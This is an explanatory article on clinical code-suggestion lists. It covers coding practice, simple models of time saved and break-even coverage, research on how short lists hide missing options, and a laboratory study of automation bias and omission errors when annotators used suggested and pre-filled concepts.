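# Short lists of suggested codes and diagnoses for clinicians: when they save time and when they mislead

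## What a list of suggested codes does, and what it replaces

A clinical code is a short identifier, usually a few letters and digits, that stands for one diagnosis, symptom or other fact about a patient. Clinicians and coding staff attach codes to patients' records so that computers can search, count and exchange information that would otherwise be recorded only as free text. Coding vocabularies contain many thousands of entries, so finding the right one takes time. Many record systems therefore show a short list, often five to ten codes, that a model has ranked as the most likely for the current note, and the user picks from it instead of searching.

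A list of suggested codes may save effort and prompt people to record things they would have left out. It may also lead them to accept a wrong code or stop looking for one that is not on the list. Few experiments measure these effects on codes directly. More research covers lists of possible diagnoses, which are used for a different task. Someone choosing a code usually knows the diagnosis and needs its label, while someone reading a list of diagnoses may still be deciding what is wrong with the patient.

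### The codes and the people who enter them

ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, sorts illnesses into categories for statistics and payment. *Autonomous International Classification of Diseases Coding Using Pretrained Language Models* reports that it has over 14,000 codes. The United States uses a much larger version, ICD-10-CM, and revises it every year. The update that took effect on 1 October 2026 added 190 codes, deleted 30 and revised four, according to ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*. SNOMED CT is used for clinical records. Its hierarchy of several hundred thousand concepts and their synonyms is detailed enough for a clinician to record a finding roughly as a colleague would describe it. Software can translate many SNOMED CT concepts into ICD-10, so a clinician may pick a SNOMED CT term while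 the billing office receives an ICD-10 code.

Who does the coding depends on the country and the setting. In the United States and the United Kingdom, hospital coding is a profession with its own training, whereas in Scandinavia junior doctors usually enter the codes and medical secretaries check them (Chomutare, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*). British general practitioners code their own consultations. Professional coders also follow rules that clinicians may never have learned. For example, a British hospital coder may code a diagnosis the doctor calls "probable" but not one the doctor calls "possible", so a code can make clinical sense and still break the coding rules.

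The same entry is then used for several purposes. Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney's *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* (2021) lists billing, performance targets tied to doctors' pay, service improvement and epidemiological research, in addition to patient care. Part of Scandinavian hospitals' income depends on the codes they report. These uses conflict. In Sensible Medicine's *There are only three things that are important in medicine*, a physician complains that ordering tests and justifying bills have too much influence on which diagnosis a doctor selects. *What does validation of cases in electronic record databases mean?* points out that having many codes for one condition saves practitioners search time but makes the data harder for researchers to pool.

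In ICD-10-CM, the code I50.9 means heart failure, unspecified, while I50.22 means chronic systolic heart failure, a long-standing weakness in the heart's pumping. Either code may be enough to justify ordering a scan, but a researcher comparing treatments for weak pumping can use only I50.22.

### Coding without suggestions

Without a ranked list, the clinician types a keyword, reads the matches, and picks one, rephrases the search or gives up. Cimino, Patel and Kushniruk (2001), in *Studying the human-computer-terminology interface*, filmed 27 clinicians in a New York outpatient clinic searching this way to enter problems, medications and adverse reactions from the hospital's own vocabulary. Of 238 entries, 71% captured what the clinician meant, 6.3% did so imperfectly and 22.7% failed. An entry took 40.4 seconds on average. The computer took less than one second of that to respond, so nearly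 all the time went on typing, reading and choosing.

Ordinary search already produces a list. The clinicians in New York saw about 16 terms at a time, leaving out the searches that found nothing and two that returned enormous results. They had trouble matching their words to the vocabulary's. Across a wider set of 447 entries, which included drug doses and frequencies, 82 went wrong. In 49 of those, the vocabulary contained the desired term but the clinician did not find it, generally because the system lacked the synonym or abbreviation they had typed. The study is old, but coding takes time in other clinics too. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a figure of about 30 seconds for a British general practitioner to code one item.

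*Accuracy and Completeness of Clinical Coding Using ICD-10 for Ambulatory Visits* (Horsky, Drucker and Ramelson, 2017) is the most detailed study of how clinicians search for ICD-10 codes. The researchers gave 23 clinicians six standardised scenarios to code in two record systems and analysed each search. The clinicians typed widely differing terms when looking for the same diagnosis. Just over half of the codes they entered were appropriate, and they left out about a quarter of the codes the scenarios called for. Inappropriate codes and variation were greatest for Crohn's disease and diabetes, which ICD-10-CM splits into many codes by complication. Clinicians omitted secondary diagnoses more often than the main reason for the visit, and they most often missed immunisation, dependence on dialysis and dependence on nicotine. A better search box would do little to prevent these omissions if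 clinicians didn't think to search for the codes.

Some of the inappropriate codes probably come from people who stop at the first acceptable match. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* suggests that many clinicians may take the first "reasonable" code the record system provides, even when a more specific one exists. The paper did not measure this, but a physician writing on The Health Care Blog describes an example. Patients were waiting, and the physician could not find the code that had worked for an earlier scan. After trying several phrasings for an abnormal chest X-ray, the physician settled on a code for abnormal imaging of "other body structures", judging it close enough to order the next scan.

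Trained people also disagree about which code is right. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, two senior French physicians independently recoded each of 100 intensive care records that the treating physician had already coded. Both matched the original main diagnosis in 34% of cases, only one did in 35%, and neither did in 31%. An experiment that scores clinicians against a single expert's codes therefore partly measures agreement with that expert.

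Clinicians also vary in whether they enter a code at all. In Swedish primary care, *Validity of registration of ICD codes and prescriptions in a research database* attributes most of the variation to the individual physician. Of the conditions it examined, physicians coded diabetes most reliably and heart failure least. The gaps also follow a pattern. Kostopoulou and colleagues had 34 British general practitioners see actors playing patients and use their usual record system, and found that most of the notes held one code or none. The notes averaged about two coded items and ten in free text, and most of the codes related to the diagnosis the doctor had settled on.

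### From note to list to click

Suppose a clinician writes a note about a 74-year-old woman with breathlessness and swollen ankles. A heart scan has confirmed chronic heart failure with weak pumping function. She also has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and is dependent on cigarettes. The clinician writes that there is no sign of pneumonia. Three codes belong in the record: chronic systolic heart failure, atrial fibrillation and nicotine dependence.

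Software can turn this text into codes in more than one way. *Clinical evaluation of MiADE* (McErlean, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one system at a London hospital. MiADE looks for phrases that match a dictionary, uses small neural networks to help interpret them, and links each phrase to a SNOMED CT concept. Easy-ICD, the Norwegian tool that Chomutare describes, scores a whole passage against 415 codes for digestive diseases. Its language model was trained on 81,089 Swedish discharge summaries and the codes that hospital staff had given them. The tool shows the model's five best codes and two from a separate component. Those two sometimes duplicate codes in the first five, so the user sees five to seven.

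A model trained on past records also learns the coding habits in them. If doctors at a hospital have mostly entered "heart failure, unspecified", a model trained on their records will tend to rank that code high even when the note supports a better one. About 80% of Easy-ICD's training data used only about 20% of the codes, so the model had few examples of the rest. Newer methods rank codes much better than older ones. AJMC's *Simple Retrieval Step Boosts AI Accuracy in Assigning ICD Codes* (2025) reports that language models which first looked up similar past cases outperformed physicians at assigning codes. A better model makes it rarer for the right code to be missing from the list, but it doesn't address how people behave when that happens.

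Suppose the list for the woman's note contains five codes: unspecified heart failure, atrial fibrillation, breathlessness, ankle swelling and pneumonia. The clinician clicks the first to add it to the record. This may take a few seconds, compared with the 40 seconds that Cimino and colleagues measured for a search.

The way a system presents its suggestions affects what they can do. Some systems show a list only when the clinician asks for it. In MiADE, for example, the user can switch the feature on when saving a note, see suggestions beside the text and click to add them. Because the software processes the whole note, the list can include a condition that the clinician had not planned to code, but this helps only clinicians who open the list.

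Type-ahead search starts from the letters the user types. The paediatric record system described in PCC's *Find and Refine Diagnoses as You Chart* matches parts of words in any order and puts the patient's active problems at the top of the menu. Searching this way helps clinicians find a diagnosis they already have in mind more quickly. It does little to remind them of other diagnoses, since someone who never types "nicotine" is unlikely to see the code for it.

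A *pre-filled suggestion* is a code that the system has already attached to the text and that the user can accept, change or delete. If a busy clinician ignores a wrong pre-filled code, it may stay in the record, whereas a wrong code in a list shown on request is recorded only if the clinician selects it.

A fixed menu of common diagnoses is somewhat different from these. It saves typing, but its contents do not depend on the note. *The influence of a specific ophthalmological electronic health record on ICD-10 coding* (Kortüm, Hirneiß and colleagues, 2016) describes one such menu, a "hit list" used at a German eye hospital.

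### Terms for lists and for errors

The five codes offered for the woman's note are a *top-k list* with k equal to five. Such a list shows the k items a model ranks as most likely, for a person to choose from. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the list includes a right answer. If 100 notes on heart failure produce 80 lists that include the right heart failure code, coverage for that diagnosis is 80%, and the woman's note is one of the 20 misses. A *prediction set* is a list whose length varies with the model's uncertainty, built to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It might have two codes for a clear note and twelve for a vague one. *Break-even coverage* is the coverage at which a list's gains when it is right equal its losses when it is wrong. Simple formulas for time and accuracy can locate this point.

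*Completeness* is the share of the codes belonging in a record that were actually entered. Suppose the clinician clicks unspecified heart failure and atrial fibrillation, then signs the note. A strict marker would find one of the three codes, while a marker who accepts any heart failure code would find two. Published figures depend heavily on this choice. In their main analysis of hospital inpatients, McErlean and colleagues counted a billing diagnosis as recorded if the problem list held anything from the same ICD-10 block, a broad group of neighbouring categories. Heart failure and atrial fibrillation share a block, so an entry for either would count for both. Their stricter check required the first three characters of the code to match, and unspecified heart failure would still pass it.

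Unspecified heart failure is a *near miss* for this patient, meaning a listed code that is related to the right one but is wrong or too vague. It could be correct for another patient, because clinicians often have to code before they are sure, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that there is no code for "I don't know". Later checks may not catch a near miss. A trade commentary, RACmonitor's *It’s Time to Address the Potential Impact of AI on Diagnosis Selection*, says that some coding staff treat the title of the selected code as the doctor's deliberate wording, so they do not query it when the chart supports something more specific.

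Accepting a wrong suggestion is a *commission error*. Clicking pneumonia is a clear example, and clicking unspecified heart failure is a milder one that a lenient marker would accept. An *omission error* is a failure to record or consider something because the system did not suggest it, as when the clinician works through the five codes and never adds nicotine dependence. Horsky's clinicians often left out nicotine dependence even without suggestions, so only a comparison with people working unaided can show how many omissions a list has caused.

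Research papers also use "omission error" for cases where a clinician does not use a correct item that was on the list. Here, the term for that is always *rejected correct suggestion*. An example is a clinician who sees atrial fibrillation among the five codes and does not select it. Raising coverage could prevent the missing nicotine code, but it would not help when a clinician passes over a correct code that is already on the list.

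Two habits of judgement may lie behind these errors. *Automation bias* means giving a system's output more weight than the evidence in the case warrants, as when a clinician records pneumonia because the software listed it, even though the note rules it out. *Anchoring* means staying too close to the first answer seen, even when later evidence points elsewhere. A clinician who picks unspecified heart failure and keeps that vague code after reading the scan report may be anchoring. Clinicians can also anchor on their own first answer, formed before any list appears.

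Researchers judge a list by the time it takes, the accuracy of the codes people enter, the completeness of the record and the errors the list causes. A gain on one measure can come with a loss on another. Without the list, the woman's clinician might have searched for 40 seconds and entered one correct code, for chronic systolic heart failure. With the list, the clinician enters two codes in a few seconds, but one is too vague. A study that measured only time and the number of codes would record an improvement, even though a researcher looking for patients with weak pumping function would no longer find her.

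## What simple theory predicts about time and errors

Suppose a clinician needs one code and would take S seconds to find it by typing keywords. With a list, the clinician first spends r seconds reading the suggestions. If the right code is there, no search is needed. If coverage is c, the right code is missing in a share 1 − c of cases, and the clinician then has to search as before. Someone who always notices that the code is missing therefore takes, on average:

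r + (1 − c)S seconds

The list saves time only if this is less than S, which means that r must be less than cS.

If a search takes 20 seconds, reading the list takes 4 seconds and the list covers 80% of cases, the clinician reads for 4 seconds every time and searches in one case out of five. The average is then 8 seconds instead of 20. If a search takes only 5 seconds, the average with the list is 4 + 1 = 5 seconds, and the list saves no time. Good type-ahead search can therefore remove most of the time advantage of a list. With the 40-second entries that Cimino and colleagues timed in New York, the same list would cut the average to about 12 seconds.

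For a code the clinician would never have looked for, such as nicotine dependence in the earlier example, S is zero. Reading the list then only adds time, and any benefit must come from a more complete record.

### Time saved by skipping checks

Clinicians do not always notice that the right code is missing from the list. Suppose that when it is missing, they accept a similar but wrong code with probability u and search otherwise. The average time becomes r + (1 − c)(1 − u)S, and a share (1 − c)u of the codes are wrong. With u at 25% and the other numbers as in the first example, the average time falls from 8 seconds to 7, and 5% of codes are wrong.

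In a study that measured only time, this clinician would look better than the careful one, saving 13 seconds per code instead of 12. The careful clinician saves time only by avoiding searches that the list made unnecessary. The other clinician's extra second comes from skipping searches that were still necessary. If u were 100%, the average time per code would drop to 4 seconds, and one code in five would be wrong.

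The true value of u could be well above 25%. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists shown five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first suggestion in 63 to 80% of assessments, although the right answer was sometimes lower on the list. Diagnosis is a different task from coding, and a clinician coding a known diagnosis should find it easier to tell that a suggestion is wrong.

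The formula also leaves out people who choose a similar but wrong code when the right one is on the list, perhaps because the vaguer code comes first. That mistake takes no extra time either, so it would not show up in a study of speed.

### Break-even coverage

People also make mistakes when they search without help, so the errors made with a list have to be compared with the errors made without one. When the right answer is on the list, people should do better than they would have done alone. Call this difference in accuracy the gain. When the right answer is missing, they may do worse, and that difference is the loss. The net effect on accuracy is:

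c × gain − (1 − c) × loss

This is zero at the break-even coverage:

loss ÷ (gain + loss)

For example, suppose clinicians choose the right code 70% of the time without a list and 90% of the time when the code is on the list. The gain is 20 percentage points. When the code is missing from the list, a quarter of them accept a similar but wrong code, and the rest search as well as they would have without the list. Their accuracy is then 75% of 70%, or 52.5%, so the loss is 17.5 points. Break-even coverage, the share of cases in which the list must contain the right code for the gains to equal the losses, is 17.5 ÷ (20 + 17.5), or about 47%. At 80% coverage, the list raises accuracy by 12.5 points.

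Professional coders using the same list would gain only 2 points if they are right 88% of the time alone and 90% of the time when the list includes the answer. If a quarter of them also accept near misses, they lose 22 points when the answer is missing, and break-even coverage is about 92%. At 80% coverage, the list would lower their accuracy by 2.8 points. Skilled coders probably check more carefully than this, but their high accuracy alone leaves less room for a list to help and more room for misplaced trust in it to do harm.

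The loss also depends on which cases the model misses. If people find those cases hard too, a near miss often replaces an answer that would have been wrong anyway. If unaided clinicians would get only 40% of the missed cases right, accepting near misses a quarter of the time lowers accuracy on those cases by 10 points instead of 17.5.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but recording pneumonia for a patient who does not have it is usually worse than recording heart failure too vaguely. If the errors a list introduces are worse than the ones it prevents, the loss should count for more. Counting the loss double in the first example raises break-even coverage from 47% to 64%.

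### The ceiling on completeness

Many records need several codes. If a record needs twelve and the list has ten slots, a clinician who uses only the list can enter at most ten of the twelve, or 83%. With five slots the limit is 42%. Wrong codes and duplicates lower the limit further. If they fill three of the ten slots, only seven useful codes remain and the limit is 58%. The clinician can search for the rest, but first has to realise that something is missing. Patients with many conditions are the most affected, since their records need the most codes.

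This can happen even when coverage is high, because a list covers a case if it includes any right answer. The list for the 74-year-old woman in the earlier example would count as covering her note because it includes atrial fibrillation, even though that is only one of the three codes she needs. Covering every code is much harder. If a model lists each needed code 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it lists every code for 73% of records that need three and 28% of records that need twelve, even if the list is long enough to hold them all.

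A rise in average completeness can also hide new omissions. Horsky's clinicians left out about a quarter of the codes they should have entered, so this example assumes 75% completeness without a list. If a list includes 80% of the needed codes, and clinicians accept 95% of those but stop searching for others, completeness rises to 76%. But among the codes that are not on the list, it falls from 75% to zero. A study would have to report listed and unlisted codes separately to detect this.

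### Why a short list can look complete

Few clinicians would stop searching altogether, but there is evidence that people underestimate how much a list leaves out. In the best-known experiments, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the method and results.

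The researchers showed college students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh category labelled "all other problems". Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers told everyone that the main branches probably did not cover all the possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each category.

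Students whose diagram lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief branches assigned most of those failures to the branches they could see. They put 43% of failures under the battery, for example, compared with 26% among students who saw the full diagram. The students with the full diagram put 39% under those three branches and 7.8% under "all other problems". If the other group had allowed for the missing branches, they would have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there.

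| Group | People | Share put under "all other problems" | Share expected if they had allowed for the missing branches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Students, full diagram | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full diagram | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

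The mechanics in the table had about 15 years of experience on average. They moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened diagram. This is slightly better than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. However, the groups of mechanics were too small for the difference from the students to be reliable, and even they left more than half of the missing share out of that category.

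Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three of the reasons researchers have proposed for the effect. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure what "all other problems" includes (ambiguity), or they may trust the diagram to show everything important (credibility). Such trust would be a particular concern with a model that is usually right.

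In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. People who came up with more causes of failure also gave a lower share to "all other problems" than people who came up with fewer. The paper's explanation is that thinking of many causes felt difficult, and people took this difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare. Asking clinicians to think of many alternatives to a list could therefore backfire, especially with those who know less about the subject.

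Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found a similar effect among doctors. They asked 59 hospital doctors in training at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second group gave the same possibilities, now partly listed separately, a total of 69%. Doctors with the short list also rated gastroenteritis about twice as likely, at 31% against 16%.

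The wording also affected a treatment decision. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the same facts about a woman with lupus, fever and a headache. Some read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". Others read a sentence that also named four more serious conditions, such as an infection inside the skull. Of the students who saw only sinusitis, 20% recommended a CT scan of the head, compared with 32% of those who saw the longer list.

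These results fit support theory, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's general account of how people judge probability (*Support Theory*, 1994). According to the theory, people judge a description of an event, not the event itself. Spelling out the possibilities within a category makes it seem more likely, and spelling out the alternatives to it makes it seem less likely. A list of suggested codes spells out the suggestions but represents the rest of the vocabulary with a search box at most.

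A later paper, *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment*, qualifies this with experiments in which naming a few examples had the opposite effect. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" to be less likely than death from "a disease", although the two mean the same thing. So a note under the list that gives a few examples of codes not shown might not make clinicians more alert to missing codes, and could make them less alert.

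Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, replicated related work with 603 Americans online and also found smaller effects than the original. The work tests the idea that people who know little about a question start by giving every option equal odds, so their answers depend on how the question divides up the options. For example, someone may start from one in two when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, but from one in seven when asked which day will be the hottest. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, reports that one effect matched the original estimate, seven went in the same direction but were smaller, and two could not be distinguished from zero. Ding and Feldman also found weaker evidence for choices than for estimates, with no consistent support for an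 effect on whether people accepted a bet.

None of these experiments involved choosing codes. A clinician who has just diagnosed heart failure will probably notice if no heart failure code is on the list. The same clinician may not notice that a code for a secondary condition is missing, because they may not have that condition in mind when the list appears. If the fault-tree results carry over to coding, a list should harm the recording of unlisted secondary diagnoses more than that of an unlisted main diagnosis.

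### The coverage of current models

Coverage is already high when the model has only a short phrase to code. In November 2026, Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues tested a model on 1,511 diagnoses written in Russian (*Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*). It ranked the right code first for 74.32% of them, in the top three for 88.15%, in the top five for 91.00% and in the top ten for 93.05%.

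These figures are for the first three characters of the code, so the vague heart failure code in the earlier example would again count as correct. Coverage of full codes would be lower unless the model always got the remaining characters right. The model begins by predicting the first letter of the code, and it found fewer of the diagnoses whose codes start with letters that were rare in its training data.

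A language model can improve the order of the list without adding anything to it. When Kopanichuk and colleagues had one choose the best of the ten candidates for every phrase, the right code came first for 80.41% of phrases, up from 74.32%. The share of phrases with the right code anywhere in the ten stayed at 93.05%. A better order may still change what people do, since the right code is more likely to be the first acceptable one they see.

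With the same figures, going from five suggestions to ten raises coverage by only about two percentage points, which saves an average of 0.4 seconds per code if a search takes 20 seconds. If each line takes 0.4 seconds to read, a clinician who reads the whole list spends 2 more seconds on the extra lines and ends up slower. A clinician who stops at the right code reads the extra lines only in the 9% of cases where the first five don't include it. This adds less than 0.2 seconds on average, so the longer list is slightly faster. But people who stop early are also most likely to settle for a near miss listed above the right code. A prediction set could avoid some of the extra reading by showing more lines only when the model's confidence is low.

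Whole notes are harder to code than single phrases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KREL*, explain that a note may need several codes from the more than 70,000 in ICD-10-CM, and that the codes can depend on each other. For example, some codes must come after a code for the underlying disease. Many earlier models chose among only 50 to 100 codes, while language models often miss rare ones. Chen and colleagues' system picks out each condition in the note, finds candidate codes for it and then checks them against the note and the coding rules. It divides its limited number of candidates roughly evenly among the conditions, so a list built this way would be less likely to fill all its slots with variants of one diagnosis.

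A Norwegian model's top five suggestions included many correct codes that it would not have assigned without a person. *Domain-Specific Pretraining of NorDeClin-Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers for International Statistical Classification*, published in August 2025, measured recall, the share of correct codes that a model finds. Recall was 82% for the model's top five codes, but 48% when the model assigned codes on its own. When the test included only the most-used codes, recall was 88% for the top five and 54% for the model on its own.

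The best-known recent result comes from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and is the basis for the AJMC report that language models outperformed physicians. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* explains the method. Researchers gave nine language models the physicians' notes from 500 emergency department visits. Each model first described the diagnosis in words. A search then found ten similar descriptions in a database of more than a million hospital records, along with how common each diagnosis was. The model used these results to choose a code. Emergency physicians and two other AI systems graded the codes without knowing whether a model or a clinician had chosen them.

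The lookup step improved the results even for small models. However, the Mount Sinai study compared the accuracy of final codes rather than coverage. Only the model read the ten descriptions, so this does not show how a clinician would use them. The study included only the main diagnosis of patients who went home from the emergency department. This leaves out the secondary diagnoses that clinicians most often forget and the complicated hospital stays where the ceiling on completeness matters most.

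### What happens as coverage rises

In the time model, a better list saves time and reduces errors as long as clinicians check it just as well. With the 20-second search and 4-second reading time from before, raising coverage from 80% to 93% cuts a careful clinician's average time from 8 seconds to 5.4. For clinicians who accept a near miss in a quarter of the cases where the right code is missing, the share of wrong codes falls from 5% to 1.75%.

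But clinicians may check less as the list improves. The right code is missing from one list in five at 80% coverage, which is often enough to keep people wary, but from only about one in fourteen at 93%. To cancel out the whole improvement in accuracy, u would have to rise from 25% to about 71%, so a smaller rise would still leave average accuracy higher than before.

Even so, it could make things worse for some patients. If u rises to 60%, the overall share of wrong codes still falls, from 5% to 4.2%, and the average time drops to about 4.6 seconds. But for a rare diagnosis whose coverage has stayed at 50%, the share of wrong codes rises from 12.5% to 30%.

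## A laboratory experiment with ten suggested codes

The harm a list does depends largely on how people behave when the right code is missing from it. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) measured this behavior in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* by removing right codes from some people's lists.

The 18 participants spent about eight hours each marking up clinical notes that other people had written. They had to highlight every mention of a symptom, disease, test, procedure or drug and link it to one of more than 400,000 concepts in a vocabulary. This required them to interpret the notes as well as find the right concepts. One example in the paper reads "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc". Here "carbo" is the cancer drug carboplatin, and "dc" means stopping the drug, although elsewhere it can mean discharge from hospital.

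Levy and colleagues call the participants clinicians and domain experts, but 14 of them were third- or fourth-year medical students and the other four were medical school graduates. They knew enough medicine to read the notes, but experienced doctors and professional coders might behave differently. Unlike the participants, a clinician coding a visit has also met the patient.

### When the right answer is missing

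In the first stage, five participants had only a search box. Six others also saw ten suggested concepts each time they highlighted a phrase, and these lists had 83% coverage. The remaining seven used a weakened list with some right answers removed, which lowered coverage to 73%. The researchers removed an answer only if the phrase did not directly match a term in the vocabulary and a better search could still find the concept.

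Everyone practised on eight short passages with feedback, using their own version of the tool, so they could learn how reliable their list was. They then annotated sections of three intensive care notes. The researchers compared these annotations with 335 reference annotations.

Participants without a list took a median of 6 seconds to label a phrase, and those with either list took 3. When the list included the right concept, the median was 2 seconds. On difficult phrases, for which even the full list lacked the answer, the median was 10 seconds with or without a list. The time model predicts that reading a list that lacks the answer adds time, but some participants may have made up the extra time by skipping the search.

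Participants with the full list also made more annotations, an average of 375 compared with 337 for those without a list. The researchers suggest that easier labelling left them less tired. Participants with the weakened list averaged 353, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups.

The extra annotations did not clearly make the records more complete. The paper's main measure, total recall, is the share of reference annotations for which a participant found both the phrase and the right concept. Median total recall was 80% with the full list and 76% in each of the other groups. With so few participants, chance could explain the difference.

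Levy and colleagues also recorded how often people went on to search after seeing a list:

| Where the right answer was | Searched, full list | Searched, weakened list |
|---|---:|---:|
| On both lists | 17% | 17% |
| On neither list (difficult phrases) | 85% | 82% |
| On the full list only | 15% | 73% |

People usually noticed when the model had failed on a difficult phrase, and they searched in more than 80% of these cases. Recall was similar in all three groups, at 52% without a list, 49% with the full list and 48% with the weakened one.

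Participants with the weakened list did worse on the phrases whose answers the researchers had removed. They searched for 73% of these phrases, and their average recall was 53%, compared with 76% in the other two groups. Levy and colleagues think participants had learned which phrases the model could handle, so when they expected the right concept to be on the list and did not see it, they were less inclined to look elsewhere.

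Some participants concluded that the vocabulary had no suitable concept, as one did for diastolic CHF, a type of congestive heart failure. Others accepted a concept that was close but inexact. For "echo", for example, they chose ultrasonography instead of searching for echocardiogram. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart, so their label was correct but too broad.

Expectation probably explains only part of the fall in recall. If everyone who skipped the search got the phrase wrong, and everyone who searched did as well as the other groups, recall would be 73% of 76%, or about 55%, close to the 53% observed. If people had searched as often as they did on difficult phrases, recall would have been only about 62%. By this rough estimate, an ordinary tendency to settle for the list lowered recall by about 14 percentage points, and misplaced expectation lowered it by another 7.

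The same tendency did little harm on difficult phrases because people without a list often failed on those too. This supports the point that the harm a list does depends on which cases the model misses. In this experiment, break-even coverage was roughly 73%, at which median recall was the same as with no list and labelling took half as long. The break-even point would be different for a model that missed different cases.

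### Labels already attached to the text

In a second stage, the same participants annotated three more notes, which had 449 reference annotations. Most participants now received pre-filled suggestions, each a highlighted phrase with a concept, which they could accept with one click. Everyone could still use the ten-item lists.

The system made a pre-filled suggestion wherever the text exactly matched a term in the vocabulary, which covered 76% of the reference annotations. It highlighted the right phrase in all of these cases and attached the right concept in 85%. One group also saw flags marking each label as high or low confidence. Another group saw additional suggestions, taken from the mistakes of two existing programs, for phrases that should not have had a label.

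When a suggestion was right, participants accepted it more than 99% of the time. The median participant without pre-filled suggestions found the right phrase and concept for 86% of the same items. Pre-filling also cut the median time for these labels from 7 seconds to 5.

But the median participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels. For a patient with a persistent cough, the system suggested "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, and ten people accepted it. Six people accepted balloon dilatation, a procedure, for a patient with apical ballooning, an abnormal bulging of the heart. The screen showed each label's concept type and had a button that gave its definition, but these participants do not seem to have used either.

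Participants accepted between 8% and 58% of the wrong labels, and their earlier accuracy did not predict how many they accepted. The participant who accepted 58% had been more accurate than their group's average in the first stage, while the one who accepted 8% had been less accurate. A hospital could not identify the people most likely to trust a wrong suggestion by testing how well they code without suggestions.

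Participants were slightly worse at removing labels from phrases that should not have had any, and kept 33% of these labels on average. Some of the labels they kept were obvious mistakes. For example, two of the five people who saw a highlight running from the end of one sentence into the start of the next kept it, though nobody in the other groups marked that text.

Correcting mistakes also used up some of the time saved. When the suggested label was wrong, participants took 5 seconds longer on average than people labelling from scratch. Participants who sped up the most tended to make more errors. Some accepted pre-filled labels in less than a second each, then went back to scan the rest of the note.

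### What people stopped adding

Pre-filling also led participants to make more omission errors, meaning that they left more phrases unmarked where the system had suggested nothing. Participants with pre-filled labels marked a median of 58% of these phrases, compared with 74% for participants without pre-filled labels.

The researchers also compared each person's performance with their own in the first stage, looking only at phrases the system would have left blank. The share of these phrases that people marked fell by an average of 12% among those who now had pre-filled labels and rose by 4% among those who did not, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the fall.

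The effect was largest for multi-word terms, where the medians were 31% with pre-filled labels and 64% without. Everyone who worked without pre-filled labels marked "decompensated CHF" (heart failure that has worsened), but only half of those who had them did. If software has already labeled "CHF", the whole phrase may seem to be labeled.

Even so, total recall was slightly higher with pre-filled suggestions, because most reference annotations had a correct suggestion and the gain on those outweighed the loss on the rest.

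The participants did not notice their omissions. In the exit survey, they all said that pre-filled labels had made the remaining phrases easier to mark. One wrote, "I made sure to double check if there were parts that were not annotated." That person marked 63% of such phrases in the first stage and 37% in the second. Only one participant in the study did better with pre-filled labels. User surveys are therefore a poor way to find out whether suggestions make people less thorough.

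The confidence flags did not help either. The system marked about a third of its labels as low-confidence, and 30% of those were wrong, compared with 10% of the high-confidence ones. Yet people who saw the flags accepted about as many wrong labels as people who didn't, and were no more accurate on the low-confidence ones. Some said they had paid little attention to the symbols. A more prominent warning might work better, but most low-confidence labels were right, so people had little reason to heed the warning.

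### Two different verdicts

Levy and colleagues concluded that lists have "minimal downside" and are unlikely to bias the results much. They were more worried about pre-filled suggestions and advised designers to use them with caution. Because participants often failed to remove labels from the wrong phrases, Levy and colleagues also recommended pre-filling only phrases that the system is likely to have identified correctly, even if people then have to find more themselves.

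The favourable verdict on lists fits how the full list performed, but it applies to lists shown only after a person has chosen a phrase, as the ten suggestions were here. Such a list cannot remind people of a phrase they have overlooked or make the rest of the note look finished.

Many clinical systems instead show one list for a whole note. Like pre-filled suggestions, such a list shows some of the codes that belong in the record and leaves the user to notice the rest. Its effect on unlisted secondary diagnoses could therefore be closer to the fall from 74% to 58% than to any result from the first stage, though Levy and colleagues did not test this.

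The conclusion also depends on people being able to tell when the model is likely to fail. They could do this with the full list, but the results with the weakened list show how much accuracy can drop when people don't expect a failure.

### Training later models on the results

Researchers often annotate clinical notes to train new models, and hospitals may train models on the codes in their records. In both cases, errors people make while using one model can become training data for the next.

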